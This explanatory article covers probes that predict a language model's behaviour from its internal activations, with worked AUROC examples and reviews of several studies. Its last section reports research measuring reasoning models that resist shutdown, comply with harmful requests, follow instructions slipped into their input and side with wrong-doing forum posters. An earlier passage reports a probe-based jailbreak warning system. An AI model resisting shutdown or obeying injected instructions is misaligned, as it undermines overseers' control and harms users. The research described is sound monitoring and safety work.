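# Whether a language model's internal activations predict its behaviour, and how context changes the prediction

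## Activations, probes and what it means to predict behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. To answer a question, a program picks one of the probable pieces, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. In computing the probabilities, the model produces many intermediate numbers, called activations or hidden states. In 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced a way to study activations by training a small classifier, called a probe, to recover some property from them while the network stays unchanged.

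Early probes for language models were trained to detect properties of the text, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. More recent ones are trained to predict what the model will do, such as answer correctly, refuse, or choose option B, often before it has produced any words. An operator with a good prediction could hold back an unreliable answer or pass a hard question to a stronger model. But a probe may succeed only because the question is recognisably hard, which could be judged from its text without looking inside the model. Models also usually receive questions along with documents, search results, hints or earlier conversation, any of which can change both the answer and the activations. Most of the published experiments use open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download, with a few billion to about 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). These models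 are far weaker than the leading models of December 2026, and results for them may not apply to stronger ones.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before the model runs, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers it learned for that token in training. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. After any layer, the vector equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a small network, the multilayer perceptron, works on each token's vector separately.

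An attention head at one position draws only on that position and earlier ones (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025), so the last token of a prompt is the only one whose vector can reflect the whole prompt. Ashok and May (2025) saw this effect in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* when they trained probes on every token of a set of reading-comprehension questions. The probes did little better than chance in the first quarter of the question, and their performance jumped at the final tokens. In chat models, the final tokens are usually formatting markers that open the model's turn, so a probe often receives the vector of a marker rather than that of a word in the question.

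The simplest probes look for a direction in the space of such vectors, in effect a weighted sum of a vector's numbers. A direction can carry meaning even though the individual numbers have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, together with the matrices that act on it, and the model would behave exactly as before.

Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, has 36 layers, each of which produces a vector of 2,560 numbers for every token. A 100-token prompt therefore produces about 9.2 million numbers. Researchers almost never use all of them. They pick a reading position, meaning one token and one layer, and work with the vector there.

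### How a researcher builds a probe

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested whether the activations of Qwen3-4B predict that a program it is about to write will work. For each of 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, Di Cicco ran the model on the prompt, stored the vector at the last prompt token, and then let the model write up to 1,024 tokens of code. Di Cicco labelled each program pass or fail using unit tests, which run a program on inputs with known results. The model passed 178 tasks, or 40.1%.

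The probe was a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the vector h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training the probe means choosing the weights w and the constant b so that these probabilities fit the known labels as closely as possible. The language model's own weights do not change.

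With 2,560 weights and only about 355 training tasks, a linear classifier could separate passes from failures perfectly even if the labels were random, so a good fit to the training data proves nothing by itself. Di Cicco therefore trained on a random 80% of the tasks, tested on the remaining 20%, and repeated this over 50 random splits. To reduce overfitting further, Di Cicco compressed the vectors before the fit and penalised large weights. Trying eight layers and reporting the best test score would tend to overstate the probe's performance, so Di Cicco chose the layer using only the training portion of each split. Layer 30 was chosen most often, in 16 of the 50 splits, though neighbouring layers did almost as well. On the held-out tasks the probe reached an AUROC of 0.881 (the next part explains the measure), against 0.657 for a predictor that used only the length of the prompt.

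Other researchers simply report the result from the best layer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, does this for some comparisons, choosing from 29 layers. Kazei warns that choosing the best layer gives a slight advantage over simpler predictors even where no signal exists, so a lead of a point or two means little.

A probe's label can be the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Ashok and May gave multiple-choice questions to Llama 3.1-8B, had it write an explanation before its answer, and labelled each run with the option it finally chose. Their probe used activations from layer 18 of 32 at the last prompt token, before the model had written any of the explanation. On ARC, a set of science questions, the probe correctly predicted 88% of the model's choices. They call this share the probe's consistency, to distinguish it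 from the model's accuracy. A probe for correctness has a different target, because correctness depends on both what the model writes and what is true.

### Accuracy, the base rate and AUROC

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. Someone who knows only that total can predict "right" every time and be 90% accurate, which is the base rate of correct answers in this set. If a probe is also 90% accurate, that accuracy alone is not evidence that the activations help predict which answers are right.

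AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) removes this advantage. It compares every question the model got right with every question it got wrong, which makes 90 × 10 = 900 pairs. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the probe gave the higher score to the question the model got right, with each tie counted as half. The blind guesser gives every question the same score, so all 900 pairs are ties and its AUROC is 0.5. A perfect ranking gives 1.

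A probe might flag 20 of the questions as risky, including eight of the ten that the model gets wrong and twelve that it gets right. With twelve false alarms and two missed errors, its accuracy is 86%, lower than the blind guesser's. But it has found most of the errors, and its AUROC reflects this. It puts 624 pairs in the right order and ties 252, which count as half, so the AUROC is (624 + 126) / 900, or 0.83.

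AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability leaves it unchanged. A high AUROC therefore does not guarantee that the probabilities are realistic, and it does not help choose the threshold for an alarm.

Kazei's experiments show why a probe's accuracy should be compared with the base rate. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, gave 549 answers that were either refusals or wrong, and 73.2% of these were wrong, so guessing "wrong" every time would be 73.2% accurate. A probe that received only each activation vector's coordinates along the two directions of greatest variation told refusals from wrong answers with 86.9% accuracy, 13.7 points above the base rate. The best probe on fuller data had an AUROC of 0.944.

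### What a successful probe establishes

Saying that activations "predict" a behaviour means only that a specified kind of classifier, given the activations, does better on questions not used to train it than it could by knowing the base rate alone. This doesn't establish where the information came from, though the possible sources are limited.

Nothing random happens while a model processes a prompt. The same weights and the same prompt give the same activations, apart from rounding. So the activations cannot hold any information about the coming behaviour that the prompt and the weights do not already fix. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved the general point for BERT, an earlier language model. They used mutual information, which measures how far knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Processing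 a sentence S cannot increase its mutual information with any property T. And because two different sentences practically never give identical vectors, one could in principle work back from the vectors to the sentence, so processing loses nothing either:

I(T; BERT(S)) = I(T; S)

In Pimentel and colleagues' paper, T was a grammatical property, but the same argument holds if T is the behaviour of a model with fixed weights. They concluded that we would learn about language from a perfect probe but nothing about the representation, and that the only thing left to study is the ease of extracting the information, which they did not define.

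A definition had appeared a few weeks earlier. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory, the message holds as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For any real reader it is close to worthless. So Xu and colleagues fix in advance a family V of predictors that the reader may use, for instance all logistic regressions. They define the remaining uncertainty about Y, given X, as the lowest average penalty that any member f of the family achieves, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that f gave to the true outcome:

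H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log f[x](y) ]

Usable information, or V-information, is the fall in this uncertainty when the reader gets to see X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

In the invented example, the base rate is 90%, so the uncertainty before using a probe is 0.47 bits, and no probe can remove more than that. The probe that flagged 20 questions leaves 0.33 bits, so it removes about 0.14 bits.

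If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. For any smaller family, computation can create usable information, whereas it can never increase mutual information. Decryption creates usable information, and a language model's layers can too, by turning a question from which a simple classifier can read little into a vector from which it can read a good deal. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) makes explicit that a probe's test score estimates V-information for the probe's family. To illustrate how V-information differs from mutual information, the paper gives the example of assigning every sentence its own whole number. This number has as much mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors do, but it is of no practical use.

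Pimentel and colleagues hold that a researcher should always use the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate of the total information. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about the form in which the model stores something, so we learn more when a linear probe succeeds than when a complicated one does. Hewitt's view seems more useful for predicting behaviour, because we already know that the total information is whatever the prompt contains. A low score could then mean either that the information is missing or that the probe can't extract it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can hold much information about a property in a strongly non-linear form and still offer little that a restricted decoder can use.

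In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, would solve mathematics problems. At the model's highest reasoning setting, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64 and a small neural network reached 0.76. A larger family of probes can do worse in practice, though not in theory, because a flexible probe needs more training data. When Lugoloobi and colleagues had the probes estimate the model's success rate instead of predicting a yes or no, the neural network did much worse than the linear probe.

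### The next word and the whole answer

Some predictions from activations are trivial. At the last layer the model computes the probabilities of the next token directly from the vector at the last position. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

y = Softmax(LN(h_L) W_U)

Here h_L is the vector after the last layer, LN rescales it, the matrix W_U turns it into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A linear probe that predicts the next token from the rescaled vector can at best recover W_U. The logit lens applies the same formula to earlier layers, which gives a rough version of the final prediction. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes a refinement, the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer and gives better-calibrated probabilities.

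This matters whenever the first token reveals the behaviour. If a model must answer with a single letter, a probe on the last layer that predicts the letter repeats the model's final step. Refusals are a similar case, since they tend to open with stock phrases, but a response that opens like a refusal may not become one. When Kazei altered the activations of Qwen3-1.7B so that wrong answers began like refusals, only about a third became refusals, and the rest went back to answering. Forcing the opening words without altering the activations had the same result.

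*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested whether activations predict tokens further ahead. Three open-weight models continued 1,200 passages of ordinary text, and linear probes were trained to predict the token a given number of steps later. Accuracy fell with every step, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better, at any layer, than guessing from overall word frequencies. Ma and Rui then gave the models the first line of a rhyming couplet. The rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, and probes on the activations at the line break predicted it far better than the earlier probes predicted ordinary text at that distance. Activations apparently predict the features of future text that the prompt already constrains, rather than future text in general.

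Ma and Rui also tested whether the models use this information. They replaced the vector at the line break with one from a prompt with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared in up to 63% of the completions. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, although probes could read the rhyme there too. Those models still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. A probe can therefore find information where the model does not use it.

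Whether a program passes its tests, or an argument ends at option B, depends on hundreds of tokens the model has not yet generated. No fixed matrix in the model computes such a property from the prompt's last vector, so a probe that predicts it is using information that the model's construction did not guarantee would be there. That information may only reflect how hard the question looks.

### What random sampling does to the ceiling

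Most chat systems sample each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. The activations at the end of the prompt are the same in both runs, because the sampling happens afterwards. A probe on these activations can at best recover the probability of each outcome, which Lugoloobi and colleagues call the expected success rate.

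This limits how high any score can be. If a model has a 70% chance of success on every question in a set, the best possible accuracy is 70% and the best possible AUROC is 0.5, even for someone who knows the weights and can compute the probabilities exactly. If it has a 90% chance on half of the questions and a 10% chance on the other half, the best possible accuracy is 90% and the best possible AUROC is 0.90. A probe with an AUROC of 0.85 on this second set is therefore close to the best possible.

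To deal with the randomness, some researchers sample many answers per question and predict the success rate. Lugoloobi and colleagues took 50 samples for smaller models and five for GPT-OSS-20B. With five samples, the estimate is typically off by about 0.2 when the true rate is one half. Other researchers score the majority answer among several samples. A third option is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. This removes the randomness, so the behaviour is a fixed function of the prompt and the ceiling on prediction is 1.

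Probes should then do best under greedy decoding, and Lugoloobi and colleagues report that they generally do. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the AUROC was 0.84 with greedy decoding and 0.76 with a majority vote over five samples, and they attribute the higher greedy score to a less noisy target. But greedy decoding scored lower in their other two comparisons, with 0.79 against 0.80 for a larger sister model and 0.68 against 0.85 for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B. A majority vote also averages out noise, and it changes which questions count as solved, so the decoding rule affects both what the probe has to predict and how well it can possibly do.

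A model's activations on a prompt partly predict how much its answers to that prompt will vary. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) sampled four answers to each of 500,000 prompts from Qwen3.5-9B. They then trained predictors that take the activations on the prompt and forecast the average activations over the answer, along with their spread. The rank correlation between predicted and observed spread was 0.83 on new prompts of the same kind (1 would be a perfect ordering) and 0.61 on a collection of prompts that provoke odd behaviour. The predictors overestimated the spread, by about half on the familiar prompts and by nearly double on the odd ones.

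### Four ways in which context can change a score

If a probe predicts correct answers well on bare questions, and its score changes when someone adds a passage of text to each question, there are at least four possible explanations for the change.

A probe's accuracy may change with context because the base rate has changed, even if the probe is no better or worse at telling apart the questions the model gets right and wrong. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 8B answered 71% of trivia questions correctly without added text, 89% with a correct passage and 36% with a misleading one. Always guessing the more common outcome would be right 71%, 89% and 64% of the time. Using AUROC only partly solves this problem, because a helpful passage does not correct errors at random, and the remaining errors may be easier or harder to pick out than the earlier ones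 were.

Context may make a model's responses more or less consistent, which changes the best AUROC any probe can reach. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on half of the questions in a set and a 10% chance on the rest, and conflicting text moves these chances to 60% and 40%. The base rate stays at one half, but the best possible AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.60.

The usable information in the activations may have changed. With a passage in the prompt, success can depend on whether the passage is reliable, and a simple probe may or may not be able to read that from the vector at the reading position. In a parallel case, the linear probe's AUROC on GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.78 to 0.64 between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, while the neural network's fell only from 0.79 to 0.76. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the signal was still present but had become harder to read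 linearly. The model's success rate also rose from 87% to 92%, so the form of the signal was not the only thing that changed.

An old probe may also fail because the activations have moved, even though they still contain the information. If added text shifts every vector by the same amount, all the probe's scores rise or fall together. Their order stays the same, and so does the AUROC, but accuracy can collapse because scores now fall on the wrong side of the old threshold. Resetting the constant b fixes this. If the text changes the direction along which successes and failures differ, the order becomes wrong too, and only retraining the probe helps. Kazei applied correctness probes trained on one set of questions to another, without retraining, and found large differences between models. The probe for Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81% of its lead over the base rate, while the lead collapsed for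 Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B.

A researcher can separate these cases by training a new probe on runs that include the added text. If the new probe does well where the old one fails, the activations have moved. If both fail, the responses may have become less consistent or the information harder to use, and the researcher can tell which by sampling several answers to each prompt.

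## Which behaviours can be predicted before the model answers

A probe has to predict different things for different behaviours. If a model must pick one of two options, the prompt already lists both possible outcomes. A refusal depends on how the model will treat a request, and a format error may appear only near the end of a long answer. Whether an answer is correct also depends on facts the model may not have learned. Some models reason at length before they answer, which can change the outcome after the probe has made its prediction.

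### The option a model will choose

Ashok and May tested several of these behaviours with the same method. Their main experiment extends the multiple-choice set-up described earlier to 27 datasets that also cover sentiment, topic, toxicity and fact checking. The model and reading position are the same. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe to predict the label that Llama 3.1 8B would give after its explanation. Fewer than 1,000 training cases were often enough.

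One of the questions asks whether osteoclasts deposit bone or resorb it. Llama's explanation begins by describing osteoclasts as cells that break down bone tissue and ends with option B, "resorb". A reader could guess the choice partway through the first sentence, but the probe has to predict it before Llama writes the first word.

The multiple-choice datasets had different numbers of options, so Ashok and May kept only the correct option and one random wrong option for each question. The probes predicted the model's choice better than chance on all eight datasets. They did best on ARC, with the 88% consistency reported earlier, and much worse on medical entrance exams (MedMCQA), physical common sense (PiQA) and the mixed academic subjects of MMLU.

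If a model is usually right, a probe may achieve these figures by identifying the right answer. It can likewise predict that the model will call a film review positive by detecting that the review is positive, and a classifier that reads only the review might do just as well. High consistency therefore does not show that the activations contain anything specific to this model.

### Predicting only when the probe is confident

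On the harder datasets, replacing the model's answer with the probe's prediction would often cause errors. Ashok and May therefore used the prediction only when the probe was confident, which they judged with a method based on conformal prediction. Conformal prediction uses labelled validation cases held out from training to control how often a classifier's predictions miss the correct label.

In the standard method, every validation case gets a score equal to one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. A high score means a bad miss. Suppose there are 99 validation cases and the user accepts an error rate of 10%. The threshold is then the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. For a new case, the method computes a score for each class and keeps every class that scores at or below the threshold. If the new case comes from the same source as the validation cases, the score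 of its true class is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing within the threshold. For n validation cases and an accepted error rate α, the threshold is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score, and

P(the true class is among those kept) ≥ 1 − α

This holds however poor the classifier is, but a poor classifier will often keep several classes, which makes the prediction useless.

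Ashok and May's experiments use a simpler rule. They take the probe's highest class probability on each validation case and look for the lowest threshold q that satisfies

(cases at or above q where the probe is right) / (all cases at or above q) ≥ 0.9

Suppose the probe's highest probability is at least 0.6 in 150 validation cases, and the probe is right in 129 of them (86%). In 100 cases it is at least 0.7, and the probe is right in 92 of them (92%). If no lower threshold reaches 90%, q is 0.7. If the probe then gives a new question probabilities of 0.74 for A and 0.26 for B, the system returns A immediately. If the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, the system lets the model write its explanation and answer. If no threshold reaches 90% on the validation cases, the system never uses the probe.

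Ashok and May describe this as a provable guarantee on the error, but the standard proof does not cover their rule. The proof bounds the error over all cases taken together, whereas their rule needs a bound for the cases where the probe is confident. The proof also does not allow for choosing a threshold because the accuracy above it reached 90% on the validation set. When there are few confident cases, a threshold can pass this test by luck. In one of their experiments, on errors in the JSON data format, consistency on confident cases fell as low as 84%, below the 90% target.

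With the threshold, the probes made predictions on an average of 37% of the multiple-choice questions. They covered more of the questions in datasets where they had been accurate overall. On MedMCQA, PiQA and MMLU they covered fewer, but were right more often than on the full test sets.

### Skipping the explanation

Each confident prediction saves the computation needed to generate the explanation. Over the 27 datasets, this cut the number of passes through the model by 65% on average, and by at least 4.7% on every dataset. Accuracy rose by about half a percentage point on average. It did not fall on 14 of the datasets, and the largest drop on any dataset was 1.34 points.

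Using a probe's early prediction in place of the model's answer can improve accuracy when the two differ, because on a two-option question exactly one of them is right. Ashok and May found that the model tended to make more errors on questions where the probe mispredicted its choice, so some of these mispredictions replaced a wrong answer with a right one.

The probes were confident on only 37% of the multiple-choice questions, so the other tasks must account for more than their share of the 65% average saving. In those tasks, such as sentiment and topic classification, the label is often obvious from the text. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much the method would save on questions that need reasoning.

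Ashok and May also trained and calibrated probes on all but one of the multiple-choice or sentiment datasets and tested them on the one left out. The average saving rose to 81%, but accuracy fell by 2.3 points. This would be expected if a threshold set on familiar data is too lenient on new data, so that the probe makes predictions in cases where the model should have answered. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the saving was 68% and accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

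The probes were slightly less accurate when the model went on to write a longer output. The correlation between output length and whether the prediction was right was about −0.06, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation. The correlation with input length was close to zero. Larger models were easier to predict in a comparison of Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

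### Refusals, format errors and low confidence

Ashok and May tested whether probes can predict refusals on two sets of questions, KnownUnknown and SelfAware, and one set of requests, WildJailbreak. Some of the questions have no answer and some of the requests are malicious, and the prompt told the model to decline these. For the question sets, the model first had to reason in writing. The probes made confident predictions on 15% of KnownUnknown, 44% of SelfAware and 83% of WildJailbreak, and over 90% of those predictions were correct.

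The difference in coverage probably reflects how visible the cue is. A malicious request often contains words that identify it, whereas recognising that a question has no answer may require some reasoning. Coverage of 15% is still useful, since an operator can act on those cases and let the model run on the rest, but it leaves about 85% of the questions in KnownUnknown without a reliable early warning.

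The tests for format errors required the model to answer in exactly three numbered points or in JSON with specified fields. Errors in the three-point format were easier to predict. For JSON, the probes made confident predictions on at least 8% of cases in two of three question-answering datasets and on none in the third.

Low confidence was even harder to predict. Ashok and May measured it in two ways: by asking the model whether it was confident, and by computing how improbable its answer was under the model's own probabilities, averaged over tokens. For the second measure, they kept only the top and bottom quarters of answers, which should make the two groups easier to tell apart. Even so, the probes typically made predictions on only about 4% of cases, though most of those predictions were correct.

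The later version of the paper, published at the NeurIPS conference, gives more prominence to failures of safety training. In it, Ashok and May report that a warning system built on the probes reduced jailbreaking by 91%. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. The usefulness of such a system also depends on how many harmless requests it stops. The average saving of 65% on 27 datasets is the same in both versions.

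### Correct answers to factual questions

A correct answer can be predicted without knowing what it is, by recognising the kind of question the model tends to get right. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a single direction in the activations is enough to make this prediction, and whether a direction found on trivia questions also works on other subjects.

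They used six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered open-ended questions with greedy decoding, and the researchers stored its activations at the last token of the question. They then averaged the vectors of all the questions the model got right, μ_true, and those of all the questions it got wrong, μ_false. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

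w = μ_true − μ_false

To score a new question with vector h, they measured how far h lies along this direction from the midpoint μ of the two averages:

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

A positive score means the vector lies on the side of the correctly answered questions. Unlike logistic regression, this method does not search for the weights that best separate the two groups, so it is less prone to overfitting. For the models tested, 160 questions were enough to find a usable direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set of 48,540.

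The researchers set aside 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, to choose the best layer for each model. Early layers did poorly, and scores levelled off around the middle of the network. The researchers then computed the direction on different TriviaQA questions and applied it unchanged to five other datasets. These cover the countries that cities are in, the birth years of notable people, the countries that won particular Olympic events, short sums such as 5 plus 2, and word problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark.

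The paper compares this with a classifier, called an assessor, trained on the same TriviaQA questions. The assessor uses an embedding of the question, a vector of 3,072 numbers computed by a separate OpenAI model, to predict whether the model will answer correctly. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

| Test questions | Direction from the model's activations | Assessor using the question text |
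|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Short sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the assessor did better than the direction in the activations for five of the six models. On other subjects the direction usually did better, by a wide margin on cities and sums. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage. Excluding trivia and word problems, the direction beat both the assessor and stated confidence in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. One exception was the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, on short sums, where stated confidence scored 0.91 and the direction 0.84. The other was Qwen 2.5 7B on Olympic medals, where the assessor did slightly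 better.

Training on trivia seems to help because the questions are so varied. Directions computed on the narrower datasets transferred only sometimes, and most were nearly at right angles to each other. The researchers conclude that some of those directions pick up cues that correlate with success in only one dataset. On birth-year questions, for example, a probe might do well just by detecting how famous the person is.

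*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, by Huang, Tao and colleagues, compares how well different features predict whether a model's answer will be correct on unfamiliar kinds of input. Across tasks that included symbol manipulation, knowledge retrieval and following instructions, the most reliable features were those with a distinctive causal role in producing the model's behaviour. A direction computed from averages may not have such a role, because it can reflect any difference between the two groups of questions.

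### "I don't know" answers

Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions despite being prompted to give an answer in a set format. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that these questions scored lower on the trivia direction than questions the models attempted and got wrong. They suggest that the direction measures confidence, and that a model answers "I don't know" only when its confidence is very low.

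Individual cases from Mistral 7B fit this reading. Among the birth-year questions it got right, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had some of the highest scores. The question about A. A. Milne had a high score, but the model answered 1892 instead of 1882.

The "I don't know" answers also complicate the AUROC figures. The researchers counted them as wrong both when computing the direction and when testing it. Part of a model's score may therefore come from predicting abstention, which could be easier than predicting which attempted answers will be wrong. Scoring only the attempted answers would show how much of the AUROC remains.

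### Mathematics and code

The trivia direction barely predicted success on GSM8K, but it predicted success on short sums with an AUROC of at least 0.78 for every model. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in problems with several steps. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues instead suggest that models represent factual and arithmetic correctness differently, which doesn't fit their results on short sums.

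The set-up may have made this worse. The models got only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems right, which suggests that they answered with little or no written working. The one reasoning model tested, a version of Qwen 32B trained on DeepSeek R1 outputs, also received no special prompting.

The direction that predicts success on trivia does not transfer to mathematics, but a different direction in the model's activations can predict success there. When the researchers trained a separate direction on each dataset, including GSM8K, each gave decent results on held-out questions of the same kind. Lugoloobi and colleagues also got useful predictions from probes trained on mathematics problems.

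Writing a program also takes many steps, and the probe that Di Cicco trained on programming tasks reached the AUROC of 0.881 reported earlier, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. To test how much of the probe's performance came from length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line predicting each of the 2,560 activation numbers from the number of tokens in the prompt, then subtracted the predictions to remove any linear relationship with length. A probe trained on what was left still reached 0.842.

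This procedure would miss any nonlinear effect of length. Di Cicco partly addressed this by giving the prompt length to three more flexible kinds of model, none of which exceeded 0.657. Difficulty is a more serious alternative explanation. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and the study did not test how well the probe ranks tasks within one difficulty level. A probe that had only learned to tell easy tasks from hard ones could also have a high AUROC.

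In Di Cicco's repair experiment, the model received its own code and the error message after each failure and tried again, up to five attempts in all. Only 20 of the 266 programs that failed at first ever passed. When this model fails its first attempt, the task nearly always stays unsolved, so an operator who could correctly predict that failure could send the task to a stronger model straight away. Newer models are much better at finding and fixing their own errors, so a first failure may be a poor predictor of whether they eventually solve the task.

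### Why errors on multiple-choice questions were hard to predict

Ashok and May report one clear failure. Their probes for predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly had close to random accuracy on every dataset. They suggest that a probe cannot detect an error if detecting it requires knowledge the model lacks. That can't be the whole explanation, because the probes for trivia and code predicted errors the models could not avoid.

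The experiments differ in how often a model can answer correctly by guessing. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions because of lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to 50 of 100 two-option questions and guesses on the rest. It will get about 75 right, and nothing distinguishes the 25 lucky guesses from the 25 unlucky ones. Even a probe that perfectly identifies the questions on which the model guesses would have an AUROC of 0.83. On open-ended questions, where guesses almost never succeed, the same probe would score close to 1. Guessing therefore lowers the highest AUROC a probe can reach, but not nearly enough to explain a result close to chance.

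The limits of linear probes may explain more. Suppose the activations represent the model's leaning between two options as a single number, strongly positive for a firm A, strongly negative for a firm B and near zero when the model is undecided. A linear probe can easily predict the choice from the sign. But most errors will occur near zero, and a linear score cannot be higher there than at both ends of the range. If right answers are split evenly between A and B, such a probe would predict errors no better than chance, even though the activations contain the information. Open-ended questions have no pair of opposite options, so a linear probe may detect the model's confidence more easily on them.

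Ashok and May found that the model was wrong more often on questions where the probe failed to predict its choice. This supports the account because it suggests that errors are more common when the model leans only weakly towards an answer. One test would be to take the probe that predicts the choice and check whether the distance of its output from an even split, in either direction, predicts errors. Another would be to train a small neural network to predict errors from the activations. If both tests failed, the activations probably contain little usable information about these errors. One weakness of the account is that models may also represent confidence along a separate direction, as the "I don't know" answers suggest, and a linear probe should have been able to use that direction here too.

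Another difference is that Llama wrote explanations before answering, while the six models tested on trivia answered directly. Written reasoning gives a model more chances to change course. But it cannot be enough by itself to make a probe fail, because the probes for code and mathematics predicted success across hundreds of tokens.

### Turns in later reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and with random sampling the same prompt can lead to different conclusions. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in four open-weight reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

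Three of the six behaviours studied were choices in two-option questions: taking a small reward now over a larger one later, choosing personal wealth, and resisting being shut down. The other three came from free-form answers: complying with or refusing a harmful request, following an instruction that someone had slipped into the model's input, and siding with the writer of a forum post whom human readers had judged to be in the wrong.

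Kortukov and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt. Between 23% and 88% of prompts produced both outcomes, depending on the model and the behaviour. For the remaining prompts, all ten responses agreed, and they regard the outcome as effectively determined before the model began to reason. Ten samples are few for that conclusion, because a behaviour with a 5% chance of occurring in any one response will be absent from all ten about 60% of the time.

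To find where in the reasoning the outcome changes, the researchers cut each response off after every sentence and had the model finish it, ten times for three of the models and 30 times for the fourth. The share of completions that show the behaviour estimates its probability at that point. Small differences in wording could change this probability a great deal. In one example, a response to a harmful request had a 70% chance of ending in compliance when it opened with "Okay, so I need to", but a 40% chance when it opened with "Alright, so I need to". A probe on the prompt alone cannot predict which opening the model will sample.

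Resampling is far too slow for everyday use, so Kortukov and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the probabilities from the activations at the end of each sentence. They used 100 prompts for training and another 100 for testing. The probes' accuracy in predicting whether a behaviour was more likely than not ranged from 64% to 91%, and it was above 70% for 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour.

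Some of these accuracies are less impressive given the base rate. In the researchers' later steering experiment, for example, gpt-oss-20b chose the wealth-seeking option in 7.7% of its ordinary responses, so always predicting the other option would have been right about 92% of the time. The errors in the predicted probabilities are better evidence. They averaged 0.2 to 0.3 for the two-option questions and mostly 0.1 to 0.2 for the free-form behaviours, and in every combination they were clearly smaller than the error from always predicting the dataset's average. Some of the remaining error comes from the labels, which are estimated from ten completions. If the true probability is one half, such an estimate is off by 0.12 on average, so even a perfect probe would appear to make errors of that size.

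The accuracies also combine all stages of a response, from the first sentence of the reasoning to the final answer, where the behaviour is already visible in the text and little is left to predict.

Kortukov and colleagues then compared these probes with a more common kind. Many researchers look for a behaviour's direction by comparing activations on answers that show the behaviour with activations on answers that don't, which produces a detector for behaviour already in the text. A probe trained this way on final answers and applied to the reasoning predicted the outcome much worse than the probes trained on all sentences. The gap narrowed in the last third of the reasoning and disappeared at the final answer. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent a behaviour they are going to show differently from one they have already shown.

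Another possible explanation for the comparison is that a probe trained only on final answers has never received activations from the middle of a chain of thought, which may differ from those at the final answer in many ways unrelated to the behaviour. If they differ mainly by a uniform shift, both of the study's measures would worsen even if the probe still ranked the cases well. Under either explanation, anyone building an early warning system should train the probe on activations from the stage at which it will be used.

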